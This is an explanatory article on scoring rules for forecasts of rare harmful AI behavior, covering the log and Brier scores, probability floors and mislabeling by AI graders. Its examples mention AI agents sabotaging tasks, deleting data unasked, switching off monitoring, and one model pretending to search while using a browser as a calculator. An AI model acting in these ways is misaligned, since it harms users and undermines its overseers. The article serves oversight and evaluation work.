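# Choosing scoring rules that reward correct forecasts of rare dangerous AI behavior

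## Forecasts of AI behavior and how a score judges them

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the actual outcome into a number. Meteorologists devised the first ones to summarize how well weather forecasts performed, and economists later used them to get people to report their probabilities honestly. AI developers and safety researchers now estimate how often an AI system will do something harmful before its release, and they can use scoring rules to judge those estimates afterwards. Many of these harms are rare, some occurring in fewer than one response in ten thousand, and for rare events the best-known scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently.

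### What the forecasts are about

The simplest forecast concerns a single event that either happens or doesn't, such as whether an AI agent (a system that works through a task on its own, using tools) will sabotage its task. The forecaster states a probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the sabotage happens and 0 if it does not. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of this form about success rather than harm, by asking AI agents how likely they were to complete a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time.

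Developers more often publish a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, puts possible violations of the company's harassment policy at about 0.056% of conversation turns, or 56 in every 100,000, before any safeguards outside the model take effect. A rate can be scored in the same way as a yes/no probability, because it is the probability that a randomly drawn response is a harm case, meaning a case in which the harmful action occurred. To score a forecast rate, one assigns that probability to every response, scores each response separately and averages the scores. If K of N responses are harm cases, the average is K/N times the loss on a harm case plus (N − K)/N times the loss on a harmless one.

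Some forecasts also predict how bad the behavior will be. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated monitor rates each simulated coding task for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Severity 4 means the behavior is part of a broader plan at odds with what the developer wants. Of 54,218 tasks, the monitor rated 13.62% at severity 1 or 2, 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3, and none at severity 4. A forecaster using this scale has to assign probabilities to levels whose frequencies differ by a factor of more than 200, including a level with no examples.

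A forecaster can be a person or an AI model. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes models dedicated to predicting another model's behavior from one sample of its written reasoning, including how consistently that model would behave if run again.

### Why anyone makes them

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an April 2024 post for the research organization GovAI, Chan proposed a way to grade such predictions. Chan noted that users will put a released model through far more situations than any tester thought of. Under the proposal, someone, perhaps the evaluation team at an AI company, sees the results of an initial set of tests and then predicts the results of a separate set without running it. A judge compares the predictions with what the model does. If the team cannot predict the second set of results, it probably cannot predict how the model will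 behave after release either.

In Chan's worked example, a regulator must approve a model before release. The regulator builds new tests on the same kind of task as the developer's own tests, but with more varied inputs. It describes the new tests to the developer in detail but doesn't let the developer run them. The developer then predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each test. A developer whose predictions are right little more than 50% of the time has shown that it understands its own model poorly, and the regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

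Chan also raised the objection that one could run more tests instead of asking for predictions, and if those looked safe too, the surprises along the way might not matter much. This is a fair point about common behaviors, but it is weaker for rarer ones, because the number of test runs needed grows in proportion to their rarity. Even OpenAI, which can replay its users' past conversations in bulk, says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Below that level, people have to extrapolate, and a track record of scored forecasts is one of the few ways to learn whether to believe their extrapolations.

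Yes/no forecasts don't work for rare harms, though. If a harmful action occurs in one test out of 10,000, a developer who always answers "no" is right 99.99% of the time without showing any ability to predict the harm. The judge needs probabilities and a way to grade them. Chan didn't set a standard for how accurate forecasts must be, but suggested, for instance, that a developer should at least beat a control group who know only basic facts such as the model's size.

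By 2026, OpenAI had made numerical forecasts part of its model releases. Before releasing a model, the company estimates its rates of misbehavior. After release, it measures those rates in real traffic, and the measured frequency is called the production rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cite Chan's post and call the result "a checkable forecast".

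### When a score rewards honesty

Write p for the forecast probability of harm and q for the true one. A scoring rule for a yes/no event consists of two functions of p: L(p, 1), the loss if the harm occurs, and L(p, 0), the loss if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Conventions differ, and some scoring systems give higher numbers to better forecasts.) The expected loss is the average over the two outcomes, each weighted by its true probability:

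L(p, q) = q · L(p, 1) + (1 − q) · L(p, 0)

A rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability q, so that L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if only the true probability achieves the lowest expected loss. The excess loss, L(p, q) − L(q, q), is the part of a forecaster's expected loss that comes from being wrong. The rest, L(q, q), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950, and John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

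A rule that fails the condition is easy to write. The forecasting website Metaculus gives an example in its *Scores FAQ*, where forecasters predict whether the next roll of a fair die will be a six. The true probability is 1/6, or about 16.7%. Under a linear loss, a forecaster loses the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who says 5% loses 0.05 on five rolls out of six and 0.95 on the sixth, for an average of 0.200. The table compares this average with those for two other forecasts, and also shows the results when the distance is squared.

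| Forecast that a six comes up | Expected linear loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.1525 |
| 16.7% (the truth) | 0.278 | 0.1389 |
| 30% | 0.367 | 0.1567 |

Under the linear loss, a forecaster who lowers the reported probability to 5% does better than one who reports the true probability, and a forecaster who reports 0% does better still, with an expected loss of 0.167. If the true probability is q and the reported probability is p, the expected linear loss is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). Whenever q is below one half, this rises with p, so the best report is zero. Above one half the best report is 100%, a result that *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, sets as a proof exercise. This property is especially bad in a score for forecasts of rare harms, because a forecaster who reports a small risk q as zero loses q on average, while one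 who reports it correctly loses 2q(1 − q), nearly twice as much.

Squaring the error removes the incentive. The expected squared loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q). The loss therefore falls as the forecast p approaches the true probability q from either side, and it is lowest only when p = q. In the table, the forecast of 5% has an excess loss of 0.1525 − 0.1389 = 0.0136.

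A strictly proper rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability q that they privately believe, which matters when money or reputation depends on the score. If q is instead the actual frequency of the event, the same inequality means that, over a long enough run, a forecaster who knows the frequency will beat one who has it wrong. This matters even when everyone is honest, for example when the forecaster is a piece of software.

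Adjusting a proper scoring rule to penalize one kind of error more heavily can make it improper. If a judge cares more about missed sixes than about false alarms, and multiplies the squared loss by five whenever a six comes up, the expected loss becomes (5/6)(1 − p)² + (5/6)p², which is lowest at p = 1/2. A forecaster who knows that the chance is one in six then does best by announcing one in two. Chan anticipated this problem in the case of the regulator. Underestimating what a model can do may be the worse mistake, since the public bears the harm, but heavier penalties for underestimates would give developers a strong reason to overestimate. Chan suggested grading the developer's reasoning as well, or watching for forecasters who repeatedly overestimate. A rule can penalize the two kinds of error unequally and remain proper, but not by simply multiplying the loss after a bad outcome.

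Calibration, which is only part of forecasting skill, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 1% chance of harm to many cases, about 1% of them turn out to be harmful. The agents that predicted 77% and achieved 22% were badly calibrated. But a forecaster who gives a model's overall rate of harm for every task can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone tell dangerous tasks from safe ones. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who correctly tells the tasks apart has a lower expected loss than one who repeats the overall rate.

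### Three forecasters

In this example, a model performs some harmful action in 1 of every 10,000 responses. That rate is realistic, since OpenAI measured severity-3 misbehavior at 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in simulated internal coding work. Three forecasters estimate the rate before release. The accurate forecaster says 1 in 10,000, the low forecaster says 1 in 1,000,000, and the high forecaster says 1 in 100.

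Over a million responses, the model will produce about 100 harm cases. The low forecaster expects one and the high forecaster expects 10,000, so each is wrong by a factor of 100. In absolute terms, though, the high forecast misses the true probability by just under 0.01, which is 100 times the low forecast's error of just under 0.0001. A company that believes the low forecaster may decide that monitoring isn't worth the expense. If it believes the high forecaster, it may hold back a model whose failures it could have managed.

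Ordinary forecasting platforms are not designed for probabilities this small. Metaculus restricts yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the accurate and low forecasters would both have to enter 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and would receive the same score. The high forecaster could still enter their intended forecast of 1%.

Any strictly proper rule gives the lowest expected loss to the accurate forecast, which is 16.7% for the die. Strictly proper rules can disagree about whether the low or the high forecast comes second. For the die, squared loss puts the 5% forecast slightly ahead of the 30% forecast, with expected losses of 0.1525 and 0.1567. The log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper, but it reverses that order, with expected losses of 0.542 for the 5% forecast and 0.498 for the 30% forecast.

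Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and they regard this as unavoidable. It happens with forecasts of numerical quantities as well as yes/no events. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compared two imperfect systems that forecast a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. One strictly proper rule ranked the second system higher, and another gave both the same score.

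Statisticians have offered reasons for particular rules but have not agreed on one. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found "no clear criterion" for preferring one proper rule to another, and *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) still described the literature on the choice as "very sparse". According to *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019), when no forecast is perfect, choosing a rule means deciding which kind of imperfect forecast one prefers.

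Forecasts of AI behavior are normally wrong to some degree. OpenAI simulated how GPT-5.4 would behave in deployment and predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of one form of misbehavior, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues report that the production rate was 35.2. A forecast that was too high by the same factor would have been about 730, and propriety alone does not determine which of the two forecasts is better.

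## The case for the logarithmic score

Under the log score, a forecaster who gives harm a probability of p loses −ln p if the harm occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 therefore loses 9.21 on a harm case and about 0.0001 on a harmless one. If the true probability is q, the excess loss is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Information theorists call this quantity relative entropy, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when the forecast p is below the true probability q and positive when it is above, so the score is strictly proper. Statisticians usually trace the score to *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952; reprinted 1992), a paper based on a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951.

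### What the three forecasters lose

The table applies the log score to the three forecasters of a 1-in-10,000 harm, over a million responses that include exactly 100 harm cases.

| Forecast | Loss on 100 harm cases | Loss on 999,900 harmless responses | Total loss | Excess loss per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 in 1,000,000) | 1,381.6 | 1.0 | 1,382.6 | 0.00036 |
| Accurate (1 in 10,000) | 921.0 | 100.0 | 1,021.0 | 0 |
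| High (1 in 100) | 460.5 | 10,049.3 | 10,509.8 | 0.0095 |

The log score penalizes the hundredfold overestimate about 26 times as heavily as the hundredfold underestimate, measured by average loss beyond that of a correct forecast. The score is known for being severe on people who call a danger too unlikely, and on each harm case it is, since the low forecaster loses 13.8 and the high forecaster only 4.6. But harmless responses outnumber harm cases by 9,999 to 1, and the high forecaster loses a little on every one of them.

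When the forecast and the true rate q are both small, the excess loss is approximately q(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the forecast divided by the true rate. Doubling a forecast that is already far too high roughly doubles the excess loss, because the r term dominates, while halving one that is already far too low adds only 0.69q, because the −ln r term dominates. The low forecaster would have to underestimate the rate by a factor of more than 10^41 to do as badly as the high forecaster.

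Metaculus warns its users about the same trade-off in individual cases. Moving from 1% to 0.1% raises a forecaster's score by only 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and lowers it by 2.3 if it does. Even so, the move raises the score on average whenever the event's probability is below about 1 in 255.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that it may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can put lives at risk. Both recommendations make most sense as comparisons with the Brier score, which squares the error and so penalizes the same overestimate 10,000 times as heavily as the underestimate. The log score also penalizes the two errors unequally.

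### Likelihood, information and betting

The oldest argument for the log score is that it measures how much probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster treats responses as independent, the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual outcomes, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A forecaster's total log loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the entire record. In a run of 10,000 responses with one harm case, the accurate forecaster loses 10.2 and the low forecaster loses 13.8. The difference of 3.6 means the accurate forecaster gave this record about 37 times as much probability as the low forecaster did.

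Statisticians care about that ratio because, if one of the competing forecasts is the true distribution, the likelihoods contain everything the data can reveal about which one it is. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues point out that this argument depends on one of the forecasts being true. They study models of human decision-making that are simple enough to interpret and so are nearly always somewhat wrong, and for those they recommend squared error. Forecasts of AI behavior have the same problem. When both forecasts are wrong, the likelihoods can still show which one made the record more probable, but they can't identify the true distribution.

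A second argument comes from information theory. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, call the log score "ignorance" and take the logarithm to base 2, so the score is in bits. If one person must tell another what happened, using a code they designed together from the forecast, the best code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with forecast probability p, so likelier outcomes get shorter messages. With a code based on the accurate forecast, it takes about 1,470 bits to report which of the million responses were harmful. A code based on the low forecast needs about 1,990 bits, and one based on the high forecast about 15,200. The excess loss measures the extra bits needed when the code is based on an inaccurate forecast.

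The same arithmetic applies to gambling. Suppose a gambler divides a stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities, and a bookmaker sets odds from a different forecast. Roulston and Smith show that the gambler's long-run rate of growth equals the bookmaker's expected log loss minus the gambler's. They tested this on forecasts of whether days at London's Heathrow airport would be warmer or colder than usual for the season. Without a forecast, the expected log loss is 1 bit. Forecasts up to three days ahead reduced it to about 0.63 bits, enough for a gambler offered even odds to increase their wealth by 29% per bet, but the advantage had disappeared by day nine.

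Roulston and Smith also give a case in which the forecaster with the better Brier score would go broke. An event has a 25% chance, a bookmaker says 5% and a gambler says 47.5%. The bookmaker's error is smaller, so the bookmaker gets the better Brier score. But the gambler has the lower log loss, and betting at the bookmaker's odds would increase the gambler's wealth by about 12.5% per bet. As they acknowledge, the argument holds only for people who can spread their stakes freely. A developer that must either release a model or hold it back can't split its stake between the two.

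The information argument has more appeal for the many developers who won't know in advance which decisions their forecasts will inform. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) starts from the observation that scientists seldom have a clear idea of what their results will be worth. It shows that choosing an experiment for its expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility, given a reasonable constraint on the utility function. In a related result, Winkler showed that only a logarithmic payoff both keeps forecasters honest and evaluates them.

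The log score has another advantage when forecasters give a whole distribution for an unknown rate instead of a single number. Its ranking of forecasters stays the same whether the rate is expressed as a percentage or as a power of ten. Du's *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* shows that a smooth change of scale like this shifts every forecaster's log score on a given outcome by the same amount. Under the other strictly proper rules Du considered, the ranking can change. Either scale is a reasonable choice for harms whose rates span several powers of ten, and it would be odd if that choice determined who forecast best.

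### The most powerful test

A judge with a limited record may care most about telling a good forecaster from a bad one as quickly as possible. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, identifies the best test for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. The test compares the ratio of their likelihoods with a threshold. No other test with the same rate of false rejections of the first hypothesis is more likely to detect the second.

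Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) connected this lemma to scoring in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If the two hypotheses are two forecasters' distributions, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between their total log scores. Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether the average difference between two forecasters' scores is too large to be due to chance. With log scores, this test has the same form as the most powerful test. When Lerch and colleagues simulated a comparison between a normal distribution and one with heavier tails, the log-score test came close to the theoretical maximum power.

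The lemma doesn't fit the Diebold–Mariano test exactly, because the test estimates its threshold from the data and the lemma applies directly only to one-sided tests in which one of the forecasts is true. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that the lemma requires the false-rejection rate to equal the intended rate exactly. The usual normal approximation doesn't guarantee this, and it is least reliable when the record contains only a few harm cases.

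For forecasts of a single overall rate, the argument has a larger gap. If each forecaster assigns one rate to every response, the difference between their total scores depends only on the number of harm cases, whichever proper rule the judge uses. Every strictly proper rule then leads to the same test of whether there are too many harm cases, provided that the judge sets the threshold correctly. The rules differ in the harm rate at which the two forecasters tie. The log score puts the forecaster with the lower rate ahead if harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 920 responses, while the Brier score does so below about 1 in 200.

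When forecasts vary from case to case, the log score can be better than the Brier score at identifying the better forecaster. Wheatcroft tested this in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, using simulated matches with probabilities derived from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches. One forecaster always used the true distribution for each match, and the other used a similar but wrong one. The log score generally gave the first forecaster the better average more often than the Brier score did. However, real forecasters are not guaranteed to be perfect as the first one was, and the outcomes of football matches are nowhere near as rare as 1 in 10,000.

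### Looking only at what happened

Suppose an AI agent can comply with an instruction, refuse it, ask for clarification or sabotage the task. Two forecasters assign probabilities to these four actions, and the agent then sabotages the task.

| Comply | Refuse | Ask | Sabotage | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1.92 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.31 |

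The first forecaster gave sabotage twice the probability and has the better log score. The second has the better Brier score because the first was so sure of compliance, and the Brier score counts errors on all four actions. If the judge merges the other three actions into "no sabotage", the first forecaster also has the better Brier score, 1.92 to 1.96 (lower is better). The two scores rank the forecasters differently only because of how the forecasters divided the remaining probability among the actions that didn't happen.

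A local rule ignores that division. Wheatcroft reports that Bernardo defended locality by arguing that a judge of a scientist's conclusions should consider "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". One can object that near-certainty about compliance is a serious mistake for someone forecasting sabotage. A defender of locality can answer that the mistake will lower the forecaster's score in other cases. The first forecaster gave refusing and asking no chance, so the rule will penalize that forecaster the first time the agent does either.

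For three or more outcomes, a strictly proper local rule has to be a version of the log score. A rule is local if the loss depends only on which outcome x occurred and the probability p(x) given to it. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, credit Bernardo with the exact result, which is that such a rule is strictly proper only if the loss is a(x) − λ ln p(x), with λ positive. The term a(x) is a constant for each outcome that forecasters can't influence, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

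The reason is fairly simple if the loss is a smooth function s(t) of the probability t given to what happened. Suppose a forecaster starts from the true probabilities and moves a tiny amount of probability from sabotage to refusal. The true probabilities give the lowest expected loss, so this move can't change the expected loss to first order. The probability times the slope of the loss, t · s′(t), must therefore be the same for sabotage and refusal. If the true probability of sabotage is 0.1, the probability of refusal could be anything between 0 and 0.9, with the other actions making up the difference, so t · s′(t) must be constant over that range. A smaller probability of sabotage extends the range as close to 1 as one likes. If the constant is −λ, then s′(t) = −λ/t, and s(t) is −λ ln t plus another constant.

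The argument fails when there are only two outcomes. If sabotage has probability t, no sabotage has probability 1 − t, so propriety requires only that t · s′(t) have the same value at t and at 1 − t. The squared error (1 − t)² meets this condition, because t · s′(t) is then −2t(1 − t), which is the same at both points. Every rule for a yes/no event is also trivially local, since the probability of harm fixes the probability of no harm. Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer either the log or the Brier score for a yes/no forecast, or for a forecast rate that a judge applies to each response.

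This limit is easy to miss. The uniqueness proof in *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) derives the log score from the two-outcome case alone, using a condition that the Brier score also satisfies. However, the proof also requires that a forecast made in stages get the same total loss as the same forecast made all at once, and this requirement does favor the log score even for yes/no forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives harm a 2% chance, and gives sabotage a 50% chance if there is harm. When sabotage occurs, the log losses for the two stages are 3.912 and 0.693, which add up to 4.605, the loss for a direct forecast of 1%. No other smooth rule has this property in general. It is attractive for a judge who breaks dangerous behavior down into steps, but a judge who scores only one overall rate has little reason to require it.

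### Credit for near misses

Locality is harder to defend when the outcomes have an order. Suppose a task turns out to be severity 3 on OpenAI's severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. One forecaster gave 90% to severity 0, 9% to severity 2 and 1% to severity 3. Another gave 99% to severity 0 and 1% to severity 3. Both lose 4.61 under the log score, although the first gave a 9% chance to an outcome nearly as bad. The ranked probability score, which adds up squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, gives the first forecaster 2.60 and the second 2.94, where lower is better.

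*Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023), which is about grading medical images, calls this sensitivity to distance "essential" for ordered categories. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) extends the idea to categories that are related by something other than a single order. A judge could use such a rule to treat refusing as closer to asking for clarification than to sabotage.

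Wheatcroft replies that one outcome can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. A rule that rewards near misses can also give strange results. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, one forecaster gives a home win 57%, a draw 33% and an away win 10%, and another gives 60%, 20% and 20%. Even if a home win is certain, the ranked probability score favors the first forecaster, who gave less probability to the home win and more to a draw that can't happen.

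Wheatcroft also suggests that people who care about a combined event should score it separately. A judge who wants to know who foresaw trouble of severity 2 or worse can score that as a yes/no question. The first forecaster gave it 10% and loses 2.30, and the second gave it 1% and loses 4.61. This handles the severity example well, as long as the judge can say in advance which thresholds matter. Someone who cares about all of them would be close to using a distance-sensitive score. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) describes the choice of rule as still an open question and advises matching the rule to the purpose of the forecast.

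### The penalty for saying zero

If a forecaster gives an outcome zero probability and it happens, their log loss is infinite, and no later forecast can reduce it. Supporters of the log score think this is correct, because a single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility. In another of Wheatcroft's simulations, a forecaster who was certain of a home win competed with one who knew when there was a 10% chance of a draw. Under the log score, the overconfident forecaster lost as soon as a draw occurred. Under the Brier score, that forecaster could recover from one draw if the run was longer than 20 matches.

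The penalty is harder to accept when the record may contain errors. If an automated monitor mislabels a harmless response as sabotage, a forecaster who gave sabotage a probability of zero is eliminated because of that mistake. A forecaster who said 1 in a trillion takes a loss of 27.6 on that response and stays in the contest.

Roulston and Smith say forecasters are responsible for replacing zeros with small probabilities that reflect their uncertainty. They cite Cromwell's rule, a maxim against assigning zero probability to anything possible. Their own method, which they call crude, was to add an imaginary run, split equally among the possible outcomes, to the 51 computer model runs behind their weather forecasts. A tester who found no harm in 10,000 responses could likewise add one imaginary response, split equally between harm and no harm, and forecast a harm probability of 0.5 in 10,001,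 or about 1 in 20,000.

A judge can instead set a floor and treat any lower forecast as equal to it, which is known as clipping. Metaculus's current limits of 0.1% and 99.9% have the same effect and cap the loss on any yes/no question at 6.91. For questions with a numerical answer, the site adds a small uniform component to every forecast distribution so that no answer within the question's range has zero density.

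A floor of 0.1% makes sense for elections and product launches, but with rare harms, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 both lose 6.91 on a harm case and 0.001 on a harmless one. In the running example, the accurate and low forecasters both end up with an excess loss of 0.00067. The low forecaster's excess loss was only 0.00036 without the floor, and it rises because the floor turns a hundredfold underestimate into a tenfold overestimate. The clipped rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper, since a forecaster who believes the risk is below 0.1% can report any number from zero to 0.1% and expect the same score.

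Whether the judge clips the probability or the loss also matters. Suppose the judge leaves the forecasts alone and caps the loss on a harm case at 6.91. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 then expects to lose 0.0079 by reporting it and 0.0069 by reporting zero. With this cap, anyone who believes the risk is below about 0.27% does best to report zero. Clipping the probability avoids this, because a forecaster who reports zero then also takes the floor's small loss on every harmless response.

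A much lower floor removes most of the difficulty. Because the log loss grows slowly as the forecast probability falls, a floor of one in a billion still limits the loss on a harm case to 20.7, three times the maximum at Metaculus. At that floor, the low, accurate and high forecasters all keep the scores they had without one.

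## The case for the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared loss from the die example. On a yes/no event, a forecaster who gives harm a probability of p loses (1 − p)² if the harm occurs and p² if it doesn't. This loss can't exceed 1, so the score needs no floor. With three or more outcomes, the judge adds up the squared errors for all of them, so the score isn't local.

If the true probability is q, the excess loss is (p − q)². Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, a commentary for medical researchers, points out that an error of 10 percentage points therefore adds 0.01 to the expected loss whatever the true risk is. The forecast closer to the truth in absolute terms also always has the lower expected loss. This isn't true of the log score, which in the die example gave a forecast of 30% a lower expected loss than the closer forecast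 of 5%.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that describe different things about a forecaster. The judge first groups together all the responses that received the same forecast. If group k contains n of the N responses, with forecast p and observed harm frequency o, and the overall harm frequency is ō, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(p − o)² − (1/N) Σ n(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

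where the sums run over the groups. These parts are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated dangerous cases from safe ones, and it lowers the loss. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is the same for every forecaster.

Suppose a million responses include 100 harm cases, 90 of them among the 10,000 responses in which the model had permission to delete files. One forecaster gives every response a probability of 1 in 10,000. Another gives 0.9% to responses with that permission and about 1 in 99,000 to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their reliability terms are zero. The second forecaster has identified the 1% of responses that contain 90% of the harm cases, yet its resolution term is only 0.0000008, against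 an uncertainty term of 0.0001. Its Brier score is therefore only 0.8% better than the first forecaster's, while its log score is 37% better.

The three parts of the score are also hard to estimate from so few harm cases. Ferro and Fricker (2012) warn in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the standard estimates are biased. Even when 10 is the correct expected number of harm cases in a group, 7 or 13 may easily occur by chance, and the formula counts the difference as a calibration error.

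### Limited losses and Selten's axioms

The best argument for the Brier score is that one surprise can't undo a long record of good forecasts. Suppose two forecasters answer many questions about events with a true probability of 60%. The first says 60% and the second says 50%. They also forecast one unlikely event, which the first gives a probability of 1 in a million and the second gives 1%. The event happens. Under the log score, the first forecaster loses 9.2 more than the second on that question and needs about 457 of the 60% questions to catch up, compared with two under the Brier score.

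The Brier score is also easy to interpret within one set of questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who always gives the observed frequency ō scores ō(1 − ō). Hoessly warns against comparing scores from different datasets, because the score depends heavily on the underlying risks. In simulations of two medical prediction problems, forecasts 10 percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064 on one problem, while perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.168 on the other. A score close to zero is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the harm is rare, since the high forecaster in the running example scores 0.0002 with a forecast 100 times too high.

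Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, derived the Brier score from four requirements:

- The order in which the judge lists the outcomes makes no difference.
- Adding an outcome with a forecast probability of zero makes no difference if it doesn't occur.
- The rule is strictly proper.
- The excess loss from forecasting p when the truth is q equals the excess loss from forecasting q when the truth is p.

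Only the Brier score, up to a change of scale, satisfies all four of Selten's axioms. The log score fails only neutrality, which requires the excess loss to stay the same when the forecast and the true rate are swapped. A forecast of 1% when the true rate is 1 in 10,000 has an excess log loss of 0.0095, but a forecast of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1% has an excess log loss of 0.036. The excess Brier loss is 0.000098 in both cases.

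Selten also objected that the log score is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. If an event has a true probability of one in a billion, a forecaster who says zero has an infinite expected log loss, although such a small error would rarely affect anyone's decisions. A judge who uses the log score must treat this error as the worst possible, which Selten thought unreasonable.

Neutrality makes sense when a judge is comparing two scientific theories and has no reason to favor either. It is harder to accept for safety forecasts, where underestimating a danger may be the worse mistake. Selten's complaint about tiny probabilities and Metaculus's floor both suit election forecasts better than forecasts of rare harms.

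### When the grader is wrong

A wrong label can hurt a forecaster's log score as much as a real surprise, and AI systems now produce many of the labels. Williams and colleagues took all their misbehavior labels from AI graders, which read each conversation and judged its last turn. They validated the graders but say the measurements "may be imperfect".

When harm is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an AI grader's decisions on 5,000 responses with human labels. People judged 146 of the responses harmful. The grader caught 70 of these but also flagged 233 harmless responses, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms were correct. It put the harm rate at 6.1%, about twice the human figure of 2.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that such errors generally raise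 the measured rate when the true rate is low and reduce it when the true rate is high.

Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000,000, and a grader catches every harmful response but also flags 1 in 100,000 harmless ones. In ten million responses, it flags about 110, of which 10 are actually harmful. The table compares a forecaster who gives the true rate with one who gives the grader's reported rate, 11 in 1,000,000.

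| Outcomes used for scoring | Log loss, true-rate forecast | Log loss, label-rate forecast | Brier loss, true-rate forecast | Brier loss, label-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 148.2 | 224.2 | 10.0000 | 10.0010 |
| Grader's labels | 1,529.7 | 1,365.9 | 109.9998 | 109.9988 |

Under the log score, the forecaster who knows the harm rate leads by 76 points when forecasts are scored against true outcomes, but trails by 164 when they are scored against the grader's labels. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster moves only from a lead of 0.001 to a deficit of 0.001, but that still ranks the wrong forecaster first. The false labels change the Brier score so little because it is not very sensitive to any difference between probabilities this small.

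No proper rule avoids the reversal. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) explains that proper rules favor good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth. A forecaster who knows how often the grader raises false alarms therefore scores best by including them in the forecast.

The Brier score's tolerance is more useful when rare events are only part of a larger set of questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a few mislabeled questions with probabilities near 0 or 1 can dominate an average log score. They cite error rates of 1–5% when an AI search system decides how questions turned out. In their model, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each label is wrong with probability η. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can then lower their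 log loss by keeping every forecast between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1/(1 + 2η). At a 5% error rate, these limits are about 9% and 91%. The Brier score also rewards some hedging. If an event is impossible but its label is wrong 5% of the time, the best report is 5% under either score.

A judge who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* gives a general method for categorical outcomes and applies it to forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing. For the Brier score, let a be the false-positive rate and b the share of harm cases that the grader misses. The corrected losses are

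- harm label: (1 − p)² + b(1 − 2p)/(1 − a − b)
- harmless label: p² − a(1 − 2p)/(1 − a − b)

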